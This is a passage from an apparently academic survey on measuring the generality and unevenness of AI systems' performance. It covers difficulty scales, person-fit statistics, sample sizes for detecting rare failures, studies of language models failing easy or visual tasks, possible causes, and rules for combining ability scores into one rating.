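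The letter series provide better evidence that the method detects real unevenness. The researchers compared the 48 people who had taken the C-test with 12 programs on the same 35 items. The people's normalised generality averaged 0.45. Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions in the letters and had high capability, between 11 and 12. They solved some difficult series with this kind of pattern but failed simple series with other patterns, so their generality was lower than most people's. These two programs are real examples of B, and a tester who looked only at capability would have ranked them highly.

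MagicHaskeller, a system that writes programs from examples and was not specifically designed for letter series, scored near the middle of the human range in both capability and generality. Several programs at the bottom always answered with the same letter. Most of these had low generality, but the one that always answered "a" had higher generality because "a" was the answer to a few easy items. High generality alone is therefore not an achievement, and a tester should always report it together with capability.

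Another experiment shows how much the results depend on the measure of difficulty. Researchers often test classification programs on a set of 150 iris flowers, which the programs have to sort into three species by petal and sepal size. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 such programs twice. In one analysis, a flower was difficult if many of the ten flowers most like it belonged to other species. In the other, difficulty was the number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower.

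| Measure of difficulty | Most capable program | Most general program |
|---|---|---|
| Similar flowers of other species | Neural network | Decision tree combined with a simple statistical method |
| Questions in a decision tree | Linear discriminant | Support vector machine |

The flowers and the programs' answers were the same in both analyses, but neither title went to the same kind of program twice.

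### Whether more capable systems are less even

People sometimes assume that a very capable system's strengths must come with weaknesses elsewhere, and an old result in psychology seems to support this. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, recounts how Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who introduced the g factor, compared a group of people of normal ability with a group of low ability. Scores on different tests had an average correlation of 0.78 in the low-ability group but only 0.47 in the normal group. Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns, though some dispute it. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, raised a similar question about machines, since it was unclear whether the best-performing methods were also the most general.

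With separate measures of capability and generality, researchers can test whether more capable individuals are less general. The 2021 experiments mostly did not show this pattern. The correlation between the two measures was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for the people who took the letter series. It was 0.92 in the experiment on recognising distorted pictures, though Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that the narrow range of difficulty contributed to this high figure. The only clearly negative correlation was −0.32, for the iris programs with the first measure of difficulty.

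These results count against the idea that greater capability always reduces generality. They are weaker evidence about Spearman's own law, which concerns correlations between tests in a group. Most of the experiments also used a single kind of test, so they measured how even success was within mazes or within letter series. The results don't settle whether capable systems perform more or less evenly across many kinds of task.

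### Person-fit statistics

Psychometricians had long had a related tool, person-fit statistics, which are useful when a total score misrepresents the test-taker's ability. For example, a weak pupil may copy the answers to some hard questions from an able neighbour, or an able candidate who is still learning English may misread several easy ones. In both cases, the pattern of right and wrong answers doesn't fit the difficulty of the questions.

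Some of these statistics compare a person's responses with a Guttman pattern, in which the person solves all the items up to a certain difficulty and none above it. This is Walker's condition applied to one person, and a system that met it would have a spread of 0. Others use the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty.

For the Rasch model, a common statistic starts from the standardised residual of each item:

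z = (x − P) / √(P(1 − P))

Here x is 1 if the person solved the item and 0 otherwise, and P is the probability of success under the model. The average of z² across all items is close to 1 for people who behave as the model predicts. In an earlier example, two people each solved two of four items with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, so both had an estimated ability of 0.

| Difficulty of item | P | z² if solved | z² if failed |
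|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 0.14 | 7.39 |
| −1 | 73% | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 12% | 7.39 | 0.14 |

The person who solved the two easy items averages about 0.25, and the person who solved the two hard ones averages about 5.05. Four items are too few for a firm conclusion, but on longer tests such differences become hard to explain by luck.

The same statistic separates A from B on a long test with items spread evenly from 0 to 10. If one unit on that scale equals one unit of the Rasch model, both systems have an estimated ability of about 6. The average squared residual is then about 0.2 for A, 5.5 for B and 46 for R.

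A's 0.2 is also a deviation from the model, under which people should fail some items slightly below their level and solve some slightly above it. Hernández-Orallo points out that psychometricians would usually class a perfect step as overfitting. Spread shows the same pattern in different units. A system that followed the Rasch model exactly, with an ability well inside the scale, would have a spread of π/√3, or about 1.8 units, which lies between A's 0 and B's 4. A's result is the best possible one for someone measuring generality, but a psychometrician would find it a little suspicious because real people seldom have such tidy results.

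Person-fit is practical because many testing organisations already fit Rasch models and can calculate the residuals with almost no extra work. But the item difficulties usually come from the human population used to fit the model. A poor fit therefore shows that the machine tends to fail on different items than people do. This may be because the machine is uneven, or because the human difficulties don't suit it. Spread avoids this problem only if the difficulties come from the instances themselves, as they did for the letter series.

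### Lining up the difficulty of different kinds of task

Rescaling the difficulties changes B's normalised generality even when the order of the instances stays the same. It is 0.33 on the original scale, 0.62 if the tester takes the square root of each difficulty and 0.08 if the tester squares each one. A stays at 1 and R at −1 under any such rescaling. The method is therefore more dependable at the extremes than in the middle, where most real systems are.

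A mistake in comparing the difficulties of X and Y matters more. The example assumes that a Y of difficulty 2 is as hard as an X of difficulty 2. Suppose a second tester decides that the Y instances are much harder than people thought and adds 8 to all their difficulties. The Y difficulties now range from 8 to 18, while the X difficulties still range from 0 to 10.

B solves every X up to difficulty 10, and every Y up to the instance that moved from 2 to 10. It therefore solves everything up to 10 and nothing above, so its spread is 0. A solves every X up to 6 and every Y up to 14 but fails the X instances in between, so its spread is 5.4. B is now the more even system instead of A, though neither system's answers have changed.

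Nobody can say which tester is right without a common scale of difficulty. Kt would provide one only where someone can calculate it, and human solving times and failure rates reflect whatever is peculiar to people. A tester who says that a machine fails easy tasks should first state what makes them easy. Often the tester means only that people find them easy. That is still worth knowing if the machine will do work that people do now, because colleagues will expect it to handle the same tasks they can.

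Even within one game, a measure of difficulty can fail to predict success. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship in Reykjavik, using each opponent's final score as the difficulty of playing against it. Zappa, the winner, won every game except a draw with Fute, the program that came last. Fute lost all its other games. By this measure, the only opponent Zappa failed to beat was the easiest one, although Fute may just have had one unusually good game.

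### Narrow tests look even

If a tester has only X tasks, B solves them all. Its capability is 10, M is 50, and its spread is √(100 − 100) = 0, the same as A's. (The normalised version is undefined here because C equals q.) With only Y tasks, B solves everything up to 2 and nothing above, so its spread is again 0. B's unevenness appears only when the tester uses both kinds of task.

A spread of 0 on an X test therefore does not measure performance on Y, and further analysis of the X results could not reveal the gap. Deep Blue would probably have looked quite general on a test made up of chess positions of every difficulty. Anyone who reports generality should specify the class of tasks it covers, as with capability, because even performance is easier to achieve across a narrower class.

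Mixing the kinds of task isn't enough either, because the curve combines them. B's success rate is 100% up to difficulty 2 and 50% above it. A coin-tossing system that solves everything up to difficulty 2, and solves each harder instance with a probability of 50% whether it is an X or a Y, would have the same curve. It would also have the same capability of 6, spread of 4 and normalised generality of 0.33.

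A buyer would want to use these two systems differently. B is completely reliable on X, so the buyer could give it all the X work and send the Y work elsewhere. The coin-tossing system is unreliable on everything above difficulty 2, but if its answers are easy to check, the buyer could let it try each instance several times.

We can tell them apart by splitting the results by kind and repeating each instance. A system that always solves instances shorter than a page and always fails longer ones would solve half the instances of each kind above difficulty 2 if half of them were short.

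| Above difficulty 2 | System B | Coin-tossing system | Short-instance system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on X | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on Y | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Same result in four attempts | Always | 1 time in 8 | Always |

Splitting the results by X and Y exposes B but cannot distinguish the other two systems. Repeating the instances shows that the short-instance system is consistent, so its success must depend on some feature of the instances, which the tester then has to find. Consistent failures are a reason to look for a kind of task missing from the list. Length is easy to notice, but a system could just as well fail on problems that contain a negation or mention an unfamiliar currency.

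People have long confused unevenness with unreliability. Lumsden, a psychometrician, proposed measuring a person's reliability by the slope of the curve that plots their success rate against task difficulty. He assumed that a person's ability wavers around an average, so the more it wavers, the flatter the curve. Hernández-Orallo objects that someone whose ability doesn't waver can still have a flat curve, because they are consistently bad at certain easy problems.

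To keep the two apart, he uses the long-run success rate on each instance and counts the instance as solved only if that rate reaches a threshold, such as 70%. The coin-tossing system's 50% is below that threshold, so it counts as failing everything above difficulty 2. Its capability falls to 2 and its spread to 0, while B keeps its capability of 6 and its spread of 4. With a threshold of 40%, the coin-tossing system would count as solving everything, and its capability would be 10. The threshold should depend on what the user needs, and the tester has to repeat each instance often enough to know whether the system's success rate reaches it. Real systems are seldom as clear-cut as these examples. On METR's tasks of about two hours, for instance, GPT-5 consistently succeeded on some, consistently failed on others, and had mixed results on the rest.

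Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, build the split into their method. Two of the four researchers also worked on the 2021 paper. They wanted a way to decide which AI models are general-purpose under the European Union's AI Act, and they propose measuring a model's level in each cognitive domain separately before judging its generality. To keep the testing affordable, they cut a list of 14 abilities down to four domains:

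- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

This would detect a model that does well at quantitative reasoning but poorly at text comprehension. It could miss a model that is weak only in an ability outside the four, so testing just those four gives weaker support for any claim broader than the legal one.

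### How many easy instances a test needs

The very easy items that designers of human tests discard are among the most useful for measuring generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend a range of difficulty so wide that every test-taker gets full marks at the bottom and fails at the top. R fails only on items below difficulty 4, so a test without those items would make it look like an excellent system.

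R would fail almost any easy item, so a handful of easy items would expose it. Rare failures are much harder to find. Suppose a system behaves like A but fails a random 1% of instances below difficulty 6. Its normalised generality is 0.985, hardly different from A's. Its average squared residual under the Rasch model is about 0.6, below the expected value of 1, so it would also pass a person-fit check. Yet an assistant with this failure rate that handles 200 simple requests a day would get two wrong a day on average. If that matters, the tester has to count failures on easy instances directly.

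Suppose that a system solves 300 easy instances drawn at random from the class. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the tester can reject a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but cannot claim that the rate is any lower. In general, n successes without a failure put the upper limit at about 3/n:

| Easy instances, all solved | Upper limit on the failure rate |
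|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The same calculation applies to a kind of task that the tester doesn't know about. If a system always fails on one kind, and that kind makes up 1% of the easy instances in the class, a tester who draws 300 of those instances at random has a 5% chance of missing it. If the tester's pool contains no tasks of that kind, drawing more instances from it won't reveal the failure.

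The limit also applies only to the mixture that the tester sampled. If half of the 300 instances are X and half are Y, each kind has 150, and the limit for each is about 2%. A tester who wanted a limit of 1% for each of 14 abilities would need 4,200 easy instances. Easy instances usually take little effort to write and score, but few tests have nearly that many.

Repeated attempts do not reduce the number of different instances required. If a system solves 30 easy instances ten times each, the 300 correct results are good evidence that it is reliable on those 30. But if its results never vary between attempts, nine of every ten add no information about the rest of the class, where its failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

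## Uneven performance in language models and its causes

Researchers have found many failures on easy problems, often in language models that also solve very hard ones. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this pattern "jagged intelligence". Developers release new models every few months, so a failure found in one model may be gone from the next.

### Larger models and easy items

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and the BigScience collaboration's BLOOM. They chose five kinds of task and a measure of difficulty for each.

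| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city near a given one | How little known the city is |
| Science | Answer basic to graduate-level questions | Human ratings |
| Transformations | Rearrange information, such as an agenda | Length of the text and amount of editing |

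To put the five measures on one scale, the researchers asked people how likely an average person would be to fail each question. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and 24,427 + 7,120 has a difficulty of about 35. The researchers gave the models every question in 15 wordings.

All the models did worse as difficulty rose, so human expectations of difficulty were a useful guide to their performance. But accuracy was rarely near 100% even on the easiest items. At the lowest level of difficulty, no LLaMA model reached 60% on any task, once lucky guesses in science were discounted. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

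These models failed some easy items within a single kind of task, so there was no set of items on which users could rely on them. System B, by contrast, never fails on X.

The failures had also become harder to notice. Early models often gave no usable answer when they could not solve a problem, but models trained to follow instructions usually gave a plausible but wrong answer. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check the answers reliably caught errors only in easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

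The study left out models that use tools or long reasoning. In a separate document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still failed in similar ways. Because these examples were hand-picked, they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

### What reasoning models changed

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these models have improved rapidly on hard problems. OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems.

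Reasoning models continued to have trouble with some easy problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested them on well-known mathematical and logical puzzles that had been changed to make the answer trivial. The models solved the originals but tended to fail the trivial versions, and their mistakes suggested that they were relying on memory of the originals. Those models are now more than a year old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

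Reasoning has also made human difficulty a poorer guide to where a model will fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that models increasingly solve mathematics competition problems that people find hard. The models' internal states still track human difficulty, but human difficulty no longer predicts their failures well. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses error rates from a nationwide exam, reports that extra reasoning changes both which items a model solves and how many, and sometimes makes the results worse.

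The more dramatic comparisons of this kind call for caution. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports model accuracy of 85.71% on logic problems that only 18% of people solved, but 28.57% on easier ones that 46% of people solved. The model accuracies are six sevenths and two sevenths, which suggests very small samples, and the difference on the easier problems was not statistically significant.

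### Strong on text and weak on pictures

The clearest gap between kinds of task involves vision. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted the WAIS-IV, a standard adult intelligence test, for models that accept both text and images. They turned the items into prompts, and clinical psychologists scored the answers by the test's own rules. They left out the subtests that require using the hands, such as arranging blocks, so they could not calculate a processing speed score.

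The six models, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dated from 2024 or slightly earlier. Human scores on each index average 100, with a standard deviation of 15.

- On verbal comprehension, which includes vocabulary and general knowledge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145, at the 99.9th percentile.
- On working memory, which includes repeating digits and mental arithmetic, several models reached the maximum of 150.
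- On perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns and noticing what a picture lacks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81, at the 10th percentile. The other five models were below the 1st percentile.

Claude's verbal and perceptual scores differ by 64 points, or more than four standard deviations. The working-memory scores need some caution because a person has to hold the digits in mind, while a language model has the entire list in its input and can copy it. As with S.F.'s 80 digits, a high digit span may not reflect the ability psychologists use the test to measure.

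Because the human test was too easy in some parts and too hard in others, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a new one with 428 items in nine subtests. They gave it to six Google models, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4. The odds of a correct answer were more than 50 times as high for the last Google model as for the first. But models improved much more slowly at spotting a missing part of a picture than at verbal tasks.

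A newer test shows a much wider gap between models and people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting patches of a given shape. A program generates the exact geometry of each problem, and an image model turns it into a realistic photograph. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 items, taking about half a minute per item. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%.

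With only 85 items, GPT-5.5's true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, but even the upper end is far below the human results. The models' errors were systematic. They undercounted more as the number of objects grew, and when they had to follow a path, they usually lost it within one or two steps. These results date from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and cover the leading models at the time.

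Reports often illustrate this gap with models that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably tell the time. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* attributes this comparison to Stanford's 2026 AI Index. A tester should repeat the example with a current model before using it.

### Unevenness between similar games

A model's performance can also vary among tasks that look alike. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a program that generates two-player betting games. In one, each player holds three cards from an eight-card deck, bets, sometimes peeks at the other's cards, and scores extra for a pair of jacks. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games that were probably new to them.

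Shadarevian and colleagues described each game on five scales:

- the number of different situations a player can face
- how much the best move depends on what happens later
- how much it depends on who the opponent is
- the value of planning around one's own cards
- the cost of a slightly wrong move

They then estimated how many chips each model gained on each game, relative to the other models. If a model's strength depended smoothly on the five scales, its results on 49 games should predict its result on the fiftieth. The model's local jaggedness is the error in these predictions after subtracting sampling noise, measured in standard deviations of a game's payoff under random play.

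The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was the most jagged, at 0.35. Qwen 3.5 followed at 0.17, and the leading models from the tournament's first round in April and May were between 0.08 and 0.12. GPT-6 Astra and two other models joined in September and faced fewer opponents, so their values are less precise.

The measure has two limitations. It compares models with each other, so it can't detect a weakness they all share. An apparent jump between similar games may come from a feature that the five scales leave out, such as instance length in the earlier example.

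The researchers solved 27 of the games mathematically and checked whether each move was the best available against an ideal opponent. GPT-6 Astra chose the best move 99.1% of the time. It played nearly as well on the harder games, though only two of the sixteen hardest were small enough to check. The strongest model's performance is therefore fairly even within this class.

This seems to conflict with a finding by Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*. They asked models for as many distinct ideas as possible in reply to 155 scientific questions, and found that the number of ideas varied more from question to question for stronger models. But that number can't go below zero and has no upper limit. A model that averages 10 ideas can fall at most 10 below its average, while one that averages 35 can fall 35 below. Much of the extra variation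 may follow from the higher averages, so it is weak evidence that capable models are less even.

### Gans's model of local unreliability

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a mathematical account of how a model can be good on average and still fail in places that its users don't expect. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the correct answers at certain points scattered at random, and estimates the answers between them. The correct answer changes along the line as a random walk, so the estimates get worse further from the known points. At a task x between neighbouring known points a and b, the expected squared error is:

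σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. Averaged over a gap, it is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the time on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is on average twice the average gap.

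Suppose using the AI gives a payoff of 1 − σ²/q, where q is the amount of error the user can tolerate, and doing without it gives 0. With q = 1, the bridge gives:

| Spans | Share of tasks | Average error | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 20% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 8 metres | 80% | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| All | 100% | 1.13 | −0.13 |

A user who can tell which span a task is on does best by using the AI only on the short spans, for an average gain of 0.13 per task. Without that knowledge, the user is better off not using the AI at all. The AI is the same in both cases, so the difference in value comes entirely from knowing where it works.

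In Gans's model, a larger AI has more known points. Doubling their number shrinks the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres and halves the average error. The long spans still take up 80% of the bridge, and their error is still four times that of the short ones. Better average performance therefore does not necessarily make failures easier to foresee.

The inspection paradox creates a gap between benchmark results and experience only if the benchmark gives short and long spans equal weight. If the weights p matched the proportions in which users meet tasks, the benchmark would give 6.8 metres, the correct average. The more troubling problem is that a user who knew the correct average would still not know which span the next task is on.

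The model also assumes that new knowledge arrives evenly. If developers added known points in the middle of the longest gaps, relative unevenness would shrink. Gans chose the random walk for mathematical convenience. The model therefore shows how a high average and hidden failures can coexist, but it does not show that real language models work this way.

### Training data and checkable answers

Training data, which Gans's known points can represent, is one obvious source of unevenness. Zhou and colleagues found that models did worse on questions about little-known cities, which presumably appear in less text. They also suggest that larger collections of training text contain more difficult examples, which could lead to simple ones being neglected during training. They did not test this explanation.

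Rare words no longer seem to be harder for language models than common ones. When Galatzer-Levy and colleagues asked for the meanings of 184 English words, models did about equally well on both. Training text may now contain even rare words often enough for models to learn them. The researchers offer poor visual training data as one explanation for the models' weakness with pictures, but they suspect the models' design more.

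Developers also choose what to train a model on after the first stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now the dominant method for reasoning models. The model attempts a problem, a program checks whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This works for mathematics and programming, but not for qualities a program cannot check, such as whether a condolence letter is tactful.

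*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) presents the same idea as a theorem. If training has a limited budget and most of it goes to a few abilities, gains must be uneven unless progress in one ability also helps the others. That exception matters because it is what people hope for when they expect training in mathematics to improve reasoning in general. Experiments are needed to measure how much progress in one ability helps the others.

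This explanation fits METR's finding that AI systems do worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. But models failed almost all of Zhang and colleagues' picture tasks, which have exact answers that a program can check. Checkable answers make it possible to train models for a task, but developers still have to do the training. If a lack of training is the main cause of these failures, scores on such tasks should rise quickly once developers train models on similar ones.

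### The form of the input

The best evidence on input format comes from two subtests in the new test by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues. Each has 39 problems about balanced scales, built on the same kind of equations, in which the model must work out which shapes weigh the same as others. One subtest describes the scales in words, and the other shows them as pictures. Over successive generations, models came close to mastering the verbal version but improved much more slowly on the pictures.

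Both versions need the same algebra, so a lack of algebra skill can't explain the difference. The verbal version gives the information that would otherwise have to be read from the picture, so the difficulty was probably in reading the pictures. Someone who tested the models only with pictures might have concluded that they were bad at algebra.

Format matters within text as well. Before a language model reads text, software divides it into tokens, which are often groups of characters that commonly occur together. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz explain in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that a model may receive "100" or "99" as one token, which makes it hard to line up the digits in 100,100,100 + 999,999. When researchers had the software group digits from right to left, as people do when they write commas in a number, the models did much better at arithmetic.

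### Incomplete learning of the steps beneath a task

People tend to assume that anyone who can do a complicated calculation can also do the sums it contains. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) tested this assumption on small neural networks, using a game for which he could calculate every correct answer.

In each round, four records each put a weight of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 9 into one of five slots. The lower step is to add up the weights in each slot. The higher task is to predict what type of board will come next. It depends on a hidden mode, which only the total in slot 1 can change:

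- If the total is 12 or less, the board is low and switches the mode off.
- If it is from 13 to 23, the board is neutral and leaves the mode as it was.
- If it is 24 or more, the board is high and switches the mode on.

When the mode is off, the next board is low with probability 1/2, neutral with probability 1/4 and high with probability 1/4. When the mode is on, the probabilities of low and high swap. A network therefore needs both the slot-1 total and some memory of earlier boards.

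Tsiokos trained networks only to predict the next board, then used a probe, a simple classifier, to read quantities from their internal states. The probe correctly read the slot-1 total on 97–98% of new boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the totals of the other four slots, which are never needed for the prediction, accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In another version of the game that required all five totals, the probe correctly read all of them on 88–95% of boards.

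The average error of the predictions was less than a fortieth of that of a predictor that knew the current board but not the history. Yet on some histories that Tsiokos constructed, the networks were about as wrong as if they had the mode backwards. In a later series, he tested three networks on all 24,435 possible boards, and they misread the type of 58, 328 and 87 boards. More than 90% of these mistakes were on boards with a slot-1 total of 11 to 13 or 23 to 25, next to the cutoffs, although fewer than 4% of all boards are in those ranges.

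Tsiokos then changed one thing at a time. The table shows how many boards each of the three networks misread in each condition. The upper two rows form one matched comparison, and the lower two form another.

| What the prediction had to work with | Boards misread |
|---|---|
| The network also learned to output the totals, but the prediction did not receive them | 331, 725, 637 |
| The prediction received those learned totals | 117, 43, 39 |
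| The prediction received exact totals as plain numbers | 317, 121, 10 |
| The prediction received exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value | 0, 0, 2 |

A network can thus compute something fairly well without using it where it would help, and how easily it can use exact information can depend on the form that information takes. Further training could also quickly damage a network's ability to add. Tsiokos took three networks that added perfectly on all 1,555 test sequences and trained them further on the prediction alone. After one update, they added correctly on only 393, 5 and 518 of the sequences. When he blocked the prediction training from changing the part that adds, all 1,555 stayed correct.

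The networks within each matched comparison had the same training data, so gaps in the data can't explain the differences. Some failures remain unexplained. Even with exact totals in the better form, only one network in three met all of Tsiokos's criteria for reliable prediction.

These networks have about 40,000 parameters, many thousands of times fewer than a large language model, and they played one artificial game. Tsiokos leaves open whether the result applies to large language models. If it does, it would explain why a model that solves hard problems can fail at the kind of easy problem that the hard ones seem to include. Training would have taught the model the easy step only as far as the hard problems required.

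### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what somebody does in a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability. A badly designed test can hide competence. Voudouris and colleagues give an example from research on dogs. Early experimenters hid a treat in a container, moved the container behind something, and left the treat there. Dogs often failed to find it, and the experimenters concluded that dogs can't track hidden objects. Later work showed that the dogs were following the container, and other tests suggest that they can track hidden objects.

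A language model may fail on an easy item for a similar reason. Removing the suspected obstacle and keeping the rest of the problem the same would test this.

| Suspected obstacle | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Zhou and colleagues used 15 wordings of each question | Newer models were steadier, but failures on easy items remained |
| Tokens | Researchers grouped the digits differently | Arithmetic improved greatly |
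| Pictures | Galatzer-Levy and colleagues put similar problems into words | Models came close to mastery |
| Too little reasoning | Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from lowest to highest | 2.4% rose to 10.6% |
| Faulty or unfair items | Zhang and colleagues gave people the same pictures | People scored 96.1% |

If a model fails a task but succeeds once the tester removes a possible obstacle, it had the ability it seemed to lack. If it still fails after several such changes, a lack of ability becomes the more likely explanation, though the tester may have overlooked an obstacle.

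When Zhang and colleagues also let models write and run their own image-processing code on the picture tasks, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, GPT-5.5's from 10.6% to 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 2.4% to 24.7%. So part of the failure came from working without tools. But the models could also enlarge and re-examine parts of each picture, and they still accepted wrong results that a glance would have corrected. In one maze, the code misidentified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the model reported a route through it.

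A further control would be to give the models the exact coordinates from which the program made each picture. If they then solved the problems, they would lack only the vision, but if they still failed, they would lack something more general.

This defence of failing models can go too far, because any failure can be blamed on the interface. Such an explanation is credible only if it predicts which change will help and that change then works. The token explanation passed this test. The defence also matters less when the form of the input is part of the task, as it is for somebody who buys a model to read photographs of wiring. That buyer gains little from learning that the model could have done the work from a written description.

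### Testing successes in the same way

Success on a task can mislead us about ability as easily as failure can. Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but his owner was unconsciously signalling to him when he reached the right number. Voudouris and colleagues compare him to neural networks that recognised objects as accurately as people did, but lost that accuracy when researchers changed the images in ways that people couldn't see. The networks had relied mostly on surface features such as texture.

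A tester can check successes by removing anything that could have produced them without the ability. Zhang and colleagues did this by withholding the pictures. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 solved 2 of the 85 items with or without the pictures, so they gave it no measurable help at that setting. The trivial versions of famous puzzles look like the originals but have different answers, so a model that recalls the original gets them wrong. Someone who can solve the hard version by reasoning should find the trivial one easy.

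Another check is to test models on new items. Shadarevian and colleagues used the 50 original games to predict how well each model would do on ten newly generated ones, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results. For six games of other types, including a board game and a negotiation, the correlation was 0.95 when the games were taken together. These successes seem to reflect skill at a class of two-player games, not just familiarity with particular ones.

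Claude Fable 5's 50.6% on the picture tasks also needs this kind of check. The model solved many of the matching tasks by cropping shapes and measuring them with code, which is a valid method. The score is evidence that a model with tools can solve such problems, but poor evidence that it can see what a person sees. On tangled loops, where the code didn't help, all three models with tools scored zero.

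## Combining several abilities into one score

Suppose a tester has measured system A at level 6 on both X and Y, and system B at level 10 on X and level 2 on Y. The tester could report these four numbers as an ability profile, which is a list of separate estimates. This profile doesn't rank the two systems, because A is ahead on Y and B is ahead on X. To rank them, the tester has to combine each system's levels into one score, and every rule for doing so assumes something about how far strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another.

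### Four rules for combining levels

For n levels, the arithmetic mean is their sum divided by n, the geometric mean is the nth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The minimum is the lowest level.

| Rule | Calculation for B | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (10 + 2) / 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Geometric mean | √(10 × 2) | 6 | 4.47 |
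| Harmonic mean | 2 / (1/10 + 1/2) | 6 | 3.33 |
| Minimum | the lower of 10 and 2 | 6 | 2 |

A scores 6 under every rule because its levels are equal. B's score depends on how much its strength in X offsets its weakness in Y.

Suppose B's level in Y fell from 2 to 1. Under the arithmetic mean, a rise in X from 10 to 11 would make up for the loss. Under the geometric mean, X would have to double to 20. Under the harmonic mean, no improvement in X would be enough, because a system at level 1 in Y scores below 2 however good it is at X. The minimum does not depend on X as long as Y is lower.

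The right rule depends on how the work combines X and Y. If task difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 10, A solves 60% of each kind of task, while B solves 100% of X tasks and 20% of Y tasks.

| How the work arrives | A completes | B completes | Rule with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate X and Y jobs in equal numbers | 60% | 60% | Arithmetic mean |
| Each job has an X part and a Y part of unrelated difficulty | 36% | 20% | Geometric mean |
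| Each job has an X part and a Y part of equal difficulty | 60% | 20% | Minimum |

The harmonic mean is suited to averaging speeds. A worker who completes 10 tasks of type X an hour but only 2 of type Y, and has equal numbers of each to do, averages 3.33 tasks an hour, which is the harmonic mean of 10 and 2.

### Units and equal weights

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates whether strengths may offset weaknesses from whether the scores share a scale. Even if a legal score and a mathematical score both range from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.05 need not be the same amount of improvement in each.

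If another tester scores Y out of 100 instead of 10, A's scores become 6 and 60, and B's become 10 and 20. A now leads by 33 to 15 on the arithmetic mean, but B leads by 10 to 6 on the minimum. Only the geometric mean leaves the comparison unchanged, with A ahead by a factor of 1.34. Few testers would mix such obviously different units, but easier questions on one test can distort the comparison in a similar way without anyone noticing.

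Reynolds points out that equal weights do not guarantee equal influence on the combined score. Suppose ten systems score between 88 and 92 on vocabulary and between 10 and 90 on vision. Averaging the two scores with equal weights will rank the systems almost entirely by vision.

### The AGI score

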